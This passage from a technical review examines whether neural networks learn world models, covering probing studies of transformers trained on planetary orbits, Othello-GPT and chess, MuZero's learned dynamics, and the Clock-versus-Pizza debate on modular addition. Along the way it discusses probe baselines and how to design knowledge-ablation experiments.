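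They studied the problem further with simple sine waves. For $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error in the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Under this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Supplying coordinates as continuous numbers avoids this problem because the input then already contains the map.

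But Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated when the transformer continued from its own predictions, sending the predicted planets into the sun or off to infinity. They therefore made a second assumption, that forecasts should tolerate small errors in past positions. They added random noise to the positions in each training example but left the target exact. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried. Without noise, bins could still work better when data were plentiful, which would explain the earlier result.

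The third assumption was that only the recent past matters. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from its current position, so two successive positions are enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues compared transformers with a context length of two positions to others with a context length of 100. They fitted linear probes to many parts of each network and reported the best score for each quantity. The quantities describing the orbit's ellipse were the lengths of its two axes and a vector whose direction gives the ellipse's orientation and whose length gives its elongation.

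| Positions visible | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse quantities ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Intermediate windows gave intermediate scores. The Keplerian network forecast better over many steps, so anyone choosing by those forecasts would have picked the network that represents force less precisely.

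This design has some gaps as a knowledge ablation. Liu and colleagues tested the short window only after adding the other two assumptions, so its effect on a transformer with bins is unknown. They also had every planet orbit the same star, which makes the force per unit of planet mass depend only on position. The network therefore did not have to infer any mass, which was part of the problem Vafa and colleagues had set.

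### How much force is already in three positions

A high probe score for force may need less explanation than it seems to. A short calculation, which does not appear in any of the three studies, shows why. Let $r(t)$ be the planet's position and $r''(t)$ its acceleration, which equals the force per unit of mass. Expanding the positions just before and just after $t$ gives

$$r(t \pm \Delta t) \approx r(t) \pm r'(t)\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}r''(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

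Adding the two versions cancels the velocity and leaves

$$r(t+\Delta t) - 2r(t) + r(t-\Delta t) \approx r''(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of three positions. A transformer with a window of two receives two of them and predicts the third. If its activations contain all three positions, a linear probe can calculate the force from them, even if the transformer never computed a force. Good prediction alone could then produce a high probe score.

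For a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' units, with their time step of 0.2, the three positions give an acceleration of 0.997, very close to the true value of 1.

It fails when a planet passes close to the sun. The tightest and most elongated orbit in their data has a long half-axis of 0.5 and an eccentricity of 0.8, so its closest point to the sun, the perihelion, is at a distance of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.1$. The acceleration there is $1/0.1^2 = 100$. Place the perihelion at $x = 0.1$, with the sun at zero. Solving Kepler's equation for this orbit puts the planet at $x = -0.288$ both one step earlier and one step later. The three positions therefore give

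$$\frac{-0.288 - 2(0.1) - 0.288}{0.2^2} \approx -19.4,$$

less than a fifth of the true acceleration of −100. The planet swings around the sun so quickly that three snapshots miss most of the pull.

A linear probe cannot correct for this, because it uses the same weights everywhere. To get the true force from the left side of the identity, it would have to multiply by about 25 on the circular orbit and by about 129 at this perihelion. Close passages also dominate the score, since the time-averaged squared force on the elongated orbit is about 270 times that on the circular one. If the probe's test data covered the full range of orbits, three positions alone would probably not reach a score of 0.999.

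Liu and colleagues do not report a decisive baseline that is easy to run, a linear regression that predicts the force from the three positions. The regression could use either the true next position or the transformer's own forecast, and it should be scored on the same test points as the probe. If it also reaches 0.999, the probe's result is evidence only of good prediction. If it falls well short, especially near perihelion, the transformer has computed something beyond that prediction.

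They also need an untrained transformer for comparison, because the force in their data depends only on the current position, which the network receives as input. If position counts as a simple input, the force has no headroom.

The perihelion example also makes it doubtful that the short-window network forecasts by simulating Newton's law one step at a time. Adding the true force times $\Delta t^2$ at that perihelion would put the planet's next position at $x = -3.5$, far from the correct −0.288. So even if the force is readable at perihelion, the network must use a different correction to predict the next position accurately.

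The identity may also explain part of the difference between the two networks. Because $\Delta t^2$ is 0.04, an error of 0.01 in one of the outer positions becomes an error of 0.25 in the force, and the same error in the middle position becomes an error of 0.5. A long-window network that stores its latest inputs slightly less precisely could therefore lose much of its force score even if it forecasts by the same theory as the other network.

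The reversal for the ellipse quantities is the best evidence that the two networks organise the same motion differently. In this simulation, two exact positions, the time between them and the direction of travel are enough to determine the whole ellipse. The short-window network could therefore in principle have computed the ellipse, yet it represented it less precisely.

### Weekly steps and coarse bins

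The same identity shows how little of the force a transformer can see in Vafa and colleagues' weekly data. This calculation, too, is an addition to the published studies. The Earth's acceleration is $4\pi^2$, or about 39.5 AU per year squared, and a week is 0.0192 years. In one week, the sun's pull therefore changes the Earth's expected position by

$$r''\,\Delta t^2 \approx 39.5 \times 0.0192^2 \approx 0.0145 \text{ AU}.$$

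One bin is $100/7000 = 0.0143$ AU wide, so the whole effect of the force is about one bin. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun, and the effect is 27 times smaller, about 0.04 bins.

Rounding three positions to the nearest bin adds a typical error of about 0.7 bins to the left side of the identity. The Earth's signal is only a little larger than that error, and Jupiter's is about 19 times smaller than the error. A transformer that saw only the last few weekly positions could hardly detect Jupiter's acceleration. To detect it, a transformer has to compare positions much further apart, since the signal grows with the square of the gap. With gaps of 14 weeks, Jupiter's signal reaches about seven bins, ten times the rounding error.

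Most planets in the training data are more like Jupiter than the Earth in this respect. Even around the heaviest stars, the weekly effect drops below one bin at about 2.3 AU, and about 95% of the training orbits are larger than that. To predict such a planet's position a week ahead, the transformer mainly needs a good estimate of its velocity, averaged over a long history, so the weekly examples do little to train it to represent the force accurately.

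In the six-month data, Jupiter's signal is about 26 bins, which is easy to see. But the inner planets move too far between observations for simple subtraction of positions to give the force. The Earth travels halfway around the sun, so the left side of the identity is 4 AU, while $r''\,\Delta t^2$ is 9.9 AU.

Given these numbers, Liu and colleagues' short window might not work with the original data, because two or three weekly positions would leave out the long history that a transformer needs to overcome the rounding. Their three assumptions may therefore work only together, and testing all eight combinations would show whether they do.

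### Where the three studies agree and conflict

All three studies support the view that a transformer can forecast orbits very well without an exact representation of Newton's force. Vafa and colleagues could not get one by fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues could read the force only roughly from frozen weights. Even with continuous coordinates, Liu and colleagues' long-window network reached an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. That is close to the ceiling of 0.83 implied by Internò and colleagues' correlation, although the data and test conditions differed.

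None of the studies shows a transformer that learned all of Newton's law of gravitation, including the masses. Internò and colleagues recovered an inverse-square term that contains neither mass, and the star's mass is constant in Liu and colleagues' data.

The findings conflict most clearly on the transformer with binned coordinates. Liu and colleagues call its poor map of space a "deal breaker" for learning a world model, and in the abstract of the later conference version they write that without their assumptions "it is impossible to learn". Internò and colleagues nevertheless read the force from such a transformer with a correlation of 0.91. Both measurements can be right, because they concern different parts of the network. The score of 0.86 comes from the vectors that represent the bins before any processing, while Internò and colleagues found the force most readable in the transformer's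 tenth block. Later layers can evidently correct some of the map's errors, so "impossible" is too strong, at least for an approximate representation.

The studies also disagree about what counts as learning a law. Vafa and colleagues require the network to use the law on a new task, while the other two teams require only that a probe can read the force. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, adds that when a network has only one task, several world models may serve it equally well. Forecasting single orbits is such a task, since fitting ellipses works well for it. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where fitting a curve to the past fails but Newton's law still holds.

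Changing the activations of Liu and colleagues' short-window network could settle whether it uses the force that their probe finds. On a circular orbit of radius 1, a researcher could alter the activations so that the probe reads a force 10% stronger while the positions decoded from them stay the same. If the network adds the force to its forecast as Newton's law suggests, the next predicted position should move about $0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.004$ units closer to the sun. Equally large changes in random directions would serve as a control. The same experiment on the long-window network, with the ellipse in place of the force, would test whether that network forecasts as Kepler did.

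## A worked case from board games: Othello and chess

Researchers have already run this kind of test on transformers trained on Othello, changing a network's activations and checking whether its predictions change accordingly. Board games also avoid the rounding and solver errors that complicate the orbit experiments.

### A network that receives only moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color. The trapped discs then change color. A player who has no such move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

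At the start, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on d5 and e4. Black can play d3, which traps the white disc on d4 between d3 and d5 and turns it black. White can then play c3, which traps the same disc diagonally between c3 and e5 and turns it white again. A network that receives only the moves "d3, c3" must compute both changes to represent the board correctly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Most later studies use the version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was trained only to predict the next move and was never given the board or the rules, so in a knowledge ablation it would be the network without injected knowledge. When Garg tested it on new games, its top prediction was a legal move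 in 99.94% of positions.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues suggested comparing a network trained only on Othello moves with one also given prior knowledge of the game, which would have been a knowledge ablation. The Othello studies that followed examined only networks trained on moves, so they show what these networks represent, but not how knowing the rules would change that.

### Reading and editing the board

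The 2022 team trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer, while nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the network, nonlinear probes misclassified about a quarter of the squares, so most of their success depended on the network's training.

The team then altered the activations until the probe decoded a slightly different board. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so they depend on the representation the probe found.

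The poor linear scores came from the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. The probes' directions could also be used to edit the model's representation of the board by vector addition.

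A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let $p$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let $r$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". If $c$ is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = r\,p.$$

Suppose the activations contain $r$ and $p$ separately, and both are balanced and independent. Then $c$ is uncorrelated with either of them, and no weighted sum of the two can predict a disc's color. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by multiplying them. The relative labels are also the natural ones for this task, because the rule for legal moves depends only on which discs belong to the player to move and which belong to the opponent.

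Later work found the same representation in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used linear probes whose accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% in the last three. Linear probes also succeeded on a transformer with only one layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

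In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how the network gets from the board to its predictions. They fitted a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the true board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, counting from zero, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. Many of these neurons respond to one specific pattern that makes a move legal, such as a line of pieces along one diagonal.

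To test this, the researchers switched off the neurons linked to one pattern. Outside the middle of the board, this reduced the probability of the corresponding move to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the predicted behavior, but the rarity of large effects suggests the network has other ways to find the same moves. Like other knockout experiments, this one does not show what a network would learn if it were given the rules.

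### How much of the board follows from who placed each disc

High probe accuracy could partly reflect information that is easy to get from the move list. Garg therefore compared the probes with three floors of increasing richness, none of which simulates any flips:

- The simplest uses only the move number and the square's position.
- The next adds whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and how far it is from the latest move.
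- The richest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago. This gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color.

About 46% of the squares in the test were empty, so always answering "empty" gives an accuracy of 0.46. The richest floor reaches 0.80 because it identifies empty squares, but it is right on only 64% of occupied squares. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

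The table shows the share of the headroom each probe recovered. Accuracy was 0.89 for the nonlinear black/white probe, 0.74 for the linear black/white probe, and 0.99 for the linear probe trained on relative labels.

| Richest information in the floor | Floor accuracy | Black/white, nonlinear | Black/white, linear | Mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 72% | 33% | 96% |
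| Recent moves | 0.66 | 68% | 24% | 96% |
| Who placed each disc, and when | 0.80–0.81 | 45% | −30% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks them. The probe for relative labels beats even the baseline given the most information. That baseline's errors all come from ignoring flips, so beating it requires information about them.

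The 45% for the nonlinear black/white probe probably understates what the network represents. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "theirs" into black and white without error. Applying that conversion to the relative probe's output would give about 0.99 accuracy for absolute colors too, and would recover over 90% of the headroom. Garg's nonlinear probe had to learn the conversion separately for each square from about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original study, so Garg treats the scores as lower bounds.

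### Different boards with the same legal moves

Even if the board can be read from a network and affects its predictions, it may not shape how the network learns something new. Vafa and colleagues tested this with their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes copies of a network on small artificial tasks and checks whether the answers depend only on the state, here the whole board. The table compares networks pretrained to predict Othello moves with networks trained on the artificial tasks from scratch.

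| Network | Respects state: from scratch | Respects state: moves first | Distinguishes state: from scratch | Distinguishes state: moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning the moves made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart. It made four of them, which read the moves one at a time and keep a running summary, better at treating identical boards alike, but it did not help the transformer do this.

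The transformer's result may depend on the test positions. Vafa and colleagues used the beginnings of 210 openings, each a different ordering of the same ten moves. Two beginnings that contain the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board, so a network that mostly ignores order could do well on both scores without computing any flips. An untrained transformer may do this because its attention tends to average over the moves, whereas an untrained RNN is sensitive to their order. Using only the complete openings would test this explanation, because every sequence would contain the same moves.

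Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves, which different boards can share. Suppose a row ends with an empty square, a white disc, a black disc and one more disc at the edge. Black can play on the empty square whatever the color of the last disc, so as far as this row is concerned, a network that predicts Black's legal moves doesn't need that color.

Their measurements support this. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when the legal moves differed, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. The boards it produced often contained errors, but the legal moves on those incorrect boards frequently matched those on the true boards.

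However, learning the moves helped the transformer with more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to say which color had more discs, its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not learned the moves. On saying whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Both tasks depend on disc colors that may not affect the next legal move. The network had therefore learned something reusable about the board, even though it did not generalize from the board on arbitrary tasks with 100 examples.

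All these comparisons vary whether a network has been trained on Othello moves. None of the networks received the rules in advance, so the differences show the value of training rather than of prior knowledge.

The kind of games a network learns from also matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding about a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, it could predict a move after one opening and reject it after the other. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random play did not have this problem, probably because random games cover far more of the possible positions.

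### Networks trained under different rules

Another way to test whether a network has learned the rules is to change them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change color, so the game differs from Othello when a move traps three or more discs in a line.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, a move is legal next to any disc of the player's own color, and the starting position is different.
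- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but scrambles the names of the squares.

Some networks trained on a single game and others on a mixture of two, with 20 million sequences from each game. All came close to the best possible predictions, and linear probes recovered the board under each set of rules. The same moves can produce different boards under different rules, so a representation of the correct board has to reflect the rules of the training games as well as the list of moves.

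The mixed networks did not keep two separate representations of the board. The researchers edited the board by adding a probe's direction $w$ to the activations $h$ in every layer,

$$h \to h + 5w.$$

Directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello changed the predictions in NoMidFlip and DelFlank almost as effectively as directions from a probe trained on the variant itself.

The probe directions for Othello and Iago initially looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a rotation that aligned the two sets as well as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. Applying a single rotation to the activations at any layer except the last also turned predictions for one game into nearly perfect predictions for the other. The network had therefore learned a common structure that did not depend on the names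 of the squares.

Some openings are possible in both games, and the network cannot know which rules apply. The best prediction then averages over the games. If $P(g \mid s)$ is the probability of game $g$ after the moves $s$, and $V_g$ is the set of legal moves in that game, the probability of a legal move $x$ is

$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{[x \in V_g]}{|V_g|},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the move is legal in game $g$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two games are equally likely and allow 8 and 10 moves. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of $0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125$, while one that is legal only in the second should get 0.05. Chawla and colleagues found that the middle layers represent which game is in progress, and changing this signal changed which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening. A matched control intervention did not.

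*MetaOthello* varies the rules of the game but doesn't give any network those rules as prior knowledge. Its variants would still work well as false knowledge in a control. A researcher could train two networks on ordinary Othello, giving one extra targets from the true board and the other extra targets from the NoMidFlip board. The two sets of targets would have the same form and agree on most moves, so any difference between the networks would come from the content of the flipping rule.

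Cao and colleagues looked for the rules themselves in the original network. They divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of illegal move. This is not very surprising, because training rewarded the network for distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones.

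Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labels by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Measuring features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few active components, raised this to about 75%. They did not intervene on these signals, so the result is only a correlation, but the measure could still be compared across networks with and without injected rules.

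### Supplying piece types in chess

A true knowledge ablation existed in chess before Othello-GPT. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers on move lists from real games, with and without some information about the pieces.

The researchers wrote each chess move as a starting square and a destination, such as g1f3, without identifying the piece. To predict where the piece on g1 can go, the network has to infer that it is a knight. For the informed networks, they inserted a letter for the piece type before a random share of the training moves, so that g1f3 sometimes became Ng1f3. At test time, they removed the letters from the game history.

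In this design, each piece-type letter gives the network an extra target to predict during training, and then an extra input for predicting the rest of the move. The full move list and the rules already determine every piece type, so a perfect player would not need the letters. They can still make learning much easier for a network that starts without the rules.

The researchers gave each network a game and the starting square of a piece, then checked whether the network predicted a legal destination. The table gives the percentage of legal predictions for the piece that moved next in the real game and for another piece that could have moved.

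| Training games | Next piece: no letters | Next piece: letters in training | Another piece: no letters | Another piece: letters in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With 15,000 games, the letters cut illegal predictions for the next piece from 26.0% to 11.6%. With 200,000 games, they had no clear benefit. The 0.7-point difference is about what chance would produce at that level of accuracy in a test of 1,000 positions. The extra games seem to have substituted for the knowledge the letters provided, as described earlier.

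Interpolating between the unaided networks on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of how much data the letters replaced. A network without letters would need about 37,000 games to reach 88.4% accuracy. With the smallest training set, adding the letters therefore had the same effect on accuracy as training on about two and a half times as many games.

Adding more letters did not always help. Toshniwal and colleagues added them to 5, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of training moves. A rate of 25% gave the best forecasts of complete moves for the two smaller training sets, and 15% was best for the largest. At 100% the forecasts were very poor, because the test histories had no letters and the network had never trained on such histories. Including every letter in the test histories removed this mismatch. With 200,000 games, 98.2% of predictions were then legal for the next piece and 95.2% for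 another piece, but those networks received more information during the test.

The effect also depended on the architecture. In LSTMs, the piece-type letters lowered the share of next-piece predictions that were legal from 60.2% to 59.5% with the smallest training set (15,000 games), but raised it from 73.8% to 77.5% with the middle one. A researcher who tested only LSTMs on the smallest set would have concluded that piece types didn't help.

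The main missing control is a placebo, in which randomly chosen letters replace the real ones. With 15,000 games, transformers larger than the standard one did worse, which suggests overfitting that almost any extra material might reduce. A placebo would test whether the letters helped for this reason. The researchers found that the real letters reduced errors in tracking pieces, which suggests that their content mattered, but measuring how much would require the placebo.

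One of their measurements cannot compare the two groups, because it uses piece letters that only the informed networks were trained on. To see where a network located the knights, they gave it the letter N and checked which square it predicted. The informed networks predicted a legal starting square 91.3% of the time with 15,000 games and 100% with 200,000. A probe on the activations could have measured both groups.

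### Predicting the complete chess state

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) built a stricter test of whether a network can track a game. After every move, the network must output 75 labels, which give the contents of the 64 squares and details such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still possible. If any label is wrong, the whole state counts as wrong.

The networks train on 10 million human games, but one test uses games of random legal moves, shortened to the same lengths as human games. These games follow the same rules but reach positions very unlike those in human play, so the test distinguishes a network that applies the rules from one that relies on common openings and familiar arrangements of pieces.

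Differences between architectures showed up on random games that were not visible on human games. Performance on human games had largely levelled off in networks with about 18 million parameters, but on random games of the same length, results still clearly depended on the architecture at around 40 million. Networks that update a running summary did much better than transformers at about 3 and 8 million parameters.

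Every network in the benchmark is trained to predict the full state, so the benchmark compares architectures and is not a knowledge ablation. An ablation would also need a group of networks trained only to predict moves, without the 75 labels. The researcher could then fit the same kind of probe to both groups and test them on random games.

### Learning the rules by playing

The game programs AlphaZero and MuZero both choose moves by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero is given the real rules and uses them to calculate the position after each move in the search. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

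In MuZero, one network encodes the current board as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, and a third uses a hidden state to predict good moves and the likely winner. In training, MuZero runs this process for five moves and compares its predictions with what happened in the game and with the results of its own searches. This training does not require the hidden state to describe the board.

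MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, so learning from experience made up for the missing rules in terms of playing strength. In Go, its search with the learned model was as effective as AlphaZero's search with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second used in training.

MuZero and AlphaZero do offer a comparison without and with built-in knowledge of the rules, but they are not closely matched. MuZero needs an additional network to predict hidden states, and its main networks had 16 blocks of layers, compared with AlphaZero's 20. It also trained by playing in an environment that enforced the rules. Because MuZero was trained to play well, equal strength does not show that it learned the rules as they would be written in a program.

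Studies of the learned model suggest that it is accurate for only a few steps. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9-by-9 Go and on Gomoku, a game of placing five stones in a row, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards. The decoded boards stayed accurate for a few moves, but by 20 moves ahead some stones were blurred or wrong. The search corrected many of these errors, although very large searches could weaken play.

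The decoder also changes what the network learns, because training it favors hidden states that encode the board. These pictures therefore come from a network trained with this incentive, and may overstate how well ordinary MuZero represents the board. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) found that without such an incentive, the hidden states MuZero predicts can lie in a completely different region from those it produces by encoding real observations.

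Guei and colleagues trained a matching version without the decoder, which makes their study a small knowledge ablation with the board as an extra training target. The version with the decoder was rated 89 Elo points higher in Go and 49 higher in Gomoku, which correspond to expected scores of about 63% and 57% against the other version. The researchers consider the effect on playing strength minor, and comparing single training runs could not establish one. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison across several environments. Adding the reconstruction target made the learned model more faithful but left performance roughly unchanged, so comparing only performance would have missed this change in the model.

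In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared learned models directly with the true rules, although they used two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout instead of board games. They trained 20 or 30 agents per task. The models predicted total reward almost exactly over short horizons, but their errors grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

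He et al. then let trained agents search without guidance from their learned move preferences. With the learned model, the search worked much less well than with the true rules in the simplest task, balancing a pole, and failed completely in the other two tasks. Swapping the model in a finished agent is closer to knockout than to knowledge ablation, but the experiment still explains how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. Its learned preferences keep the search among familiar moves, where the model's predictions are most reliable.

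## Judging what a difference between the networks shows

MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model, so equal performance does not imply equal knowledge. A knowledge ablation therefore has to answer two separate questions: whether the supplied knowledge improves performance, and whether the unaided network represents the same quantity above the floor. (A Shapley share divides up a gain in performance, so it bears only on the first.)

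### Four possible results

Suppose the damping $c$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 across springs, with $k = 4$ and a mass of 1. The unaided network receives the last three positions, 0.1 seconds apart, and the informed network also receives $c$. If the test states don't depend on $c$, the latest position can't be used to predict the damping, so the floor for a probe is 0. Three exact positions almost always determine $c$, so the ceiling is close to 1.

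| | Unaided network represents $c$ above the floor | Unaided network's probe score is at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying $c$ improves forecasts | Present but unused; too imprecise; easier training | Not learned; held in another form; easier training |
| Supplying $c$ makes no difference | Already learned; ignored by the informed network; not needed for this test | Irrelevant to this test; ignored by the informed network; held in another form |

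"No difference" should mean that the confidence interval excludes any improvement large enough to matter. If supplying $c$ makes forecasts worse, the first thing to check is how the researcher supplied it.

When the informed network forecasts better even though a probe can read $c$ from the unaided one, the unaided network may not be using what the probe finds. To test this, the researcher changes the activations at every step of a rollout so that the probe reads 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the network uses that signal, the share of the swing left after one full oscillation should fall from 73% to 39%. The signal may also be too imprecise. A probe score of 0.95 allows a typical error of 0.05 in $c$, enough to make the swing 21% too small after three oscillations. If so, writing the exact value of $c$ into the activations should close most of the gap between the two networks. If neither change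 has much effect, the extra input may just have made training easier. The researcher can check this by training the unaided network for longer and by testing a placebo input.

If supplying $c$ helps and the probe finds nothing, the unaided network may still have learned the damping, because it could represent the friction force, $-cv$, instead of $c$. Velocity is positive as often as negative, so the force is uncorrelated with $c$ and a linear probe for $c$ would miss it. A probe for the force can't show that the network computes it, because $-cv = v' + 4q$ and three successive positions give the acceleration approximately, so the probe would do well on the raw inputs too. A better test is to change the force signal inside the network and see whether the forecast changes. Training on more examples can show whether the network was merely slow to learn. If $c$ then becomes readable and the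 gap between the networks closes, the extra examples were enough for it to learn the damping.

When supplying $c$ makes no difference and the unaided network represents it, that network may have already learned what it wasn't given. A test of single steps could not show this, because a network that used average damping for every spring would be off by only about 0.004 one step ahead, for a block moving at speed 1. Long rollouts are more demanding. The researcher should also feed the informed network a false value of $c$. If its forecasts don't change, it was not using the input, and its equal performance is no evidence about what the unaided network learned.

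In the remaining case, the informed network forecasts no better than the unaided one, and the probe cannot read the damping from the unaided network. Because the rules are known, the researcher can compare both networks with an exact predictor that assumes average damping. For a spring without friction, this predictor would forecast that 53% of the swing remains after one oscillation, when the true figure is 100%. If both networks forecast such springs accurately, the unaided one must represent the damping in a form the probe did not detect. If both do about as badly as the exact predictor, the informed network is probably not using $c$. If the exact predictor also does well, damping was irrelevant to the test.

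### What the informed network can be evidence of

By itself, the informed network's internal structure is evidence only about that network. The tests above therefore use the informed network for its forecasts and its response to a false input, and look for learned structure in the unaided one. Even if the informed network contains a separate friction term and both networks forecast equally well, inferring that the unaided network has the same term requires assuming that training leads both to the same solution. The two-step recursion shows that a perfect forecast doesn't require a friction term.

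The best-known experimental case against the premise is Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock with 59 numbers. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at

$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/59,$$

for some whole number $k$. One way to add two numbers is then to add their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It requires multiplying the coordinates, and attention can do that.

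The other way, the Pizza, averages the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the line identifies the answer. The midpoint's distance from the center depends on $a - b$. When the numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the center and the answer is hard to read, a problem that a Clock doesn't have. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that when the answer is hard to read from one, it can be read from others.

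This gives the two methods different signatures. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, which weights both numbers equally whatever they are. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. They then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Among networks with circular representations and perfect accuracy, the measures switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers used circles.

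In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They studied groups of neurons together in hundreds of trained networks and found that the supposed Clock networks also form the Pizza's disc of midpoints. On a measure of where neurons respond most strongly, networks with constant and ordinary attention were about 0.03 apart, and both were at least 0.17 from a design that keeps the two numbers separate. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions.

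The rebuttal is convincing about the first layer, but "the same algorithm" slightly overstates the similarity between the networks. The small differences were statistically significant. On one of Zhong and colleagues' own measures, how symmetrically the output responds to the two inputs, the networks differed by 0.78, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves label a very strong difference. It seems most likely that the networks share a family of representations but use them differently. Researchers running a knowledge ablation should therefore specify in advance the level at which two solutions count as the same.

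### Many explanations of one network

Even a single network may have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the task alone. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each allowed an average of 536 consistent ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons.

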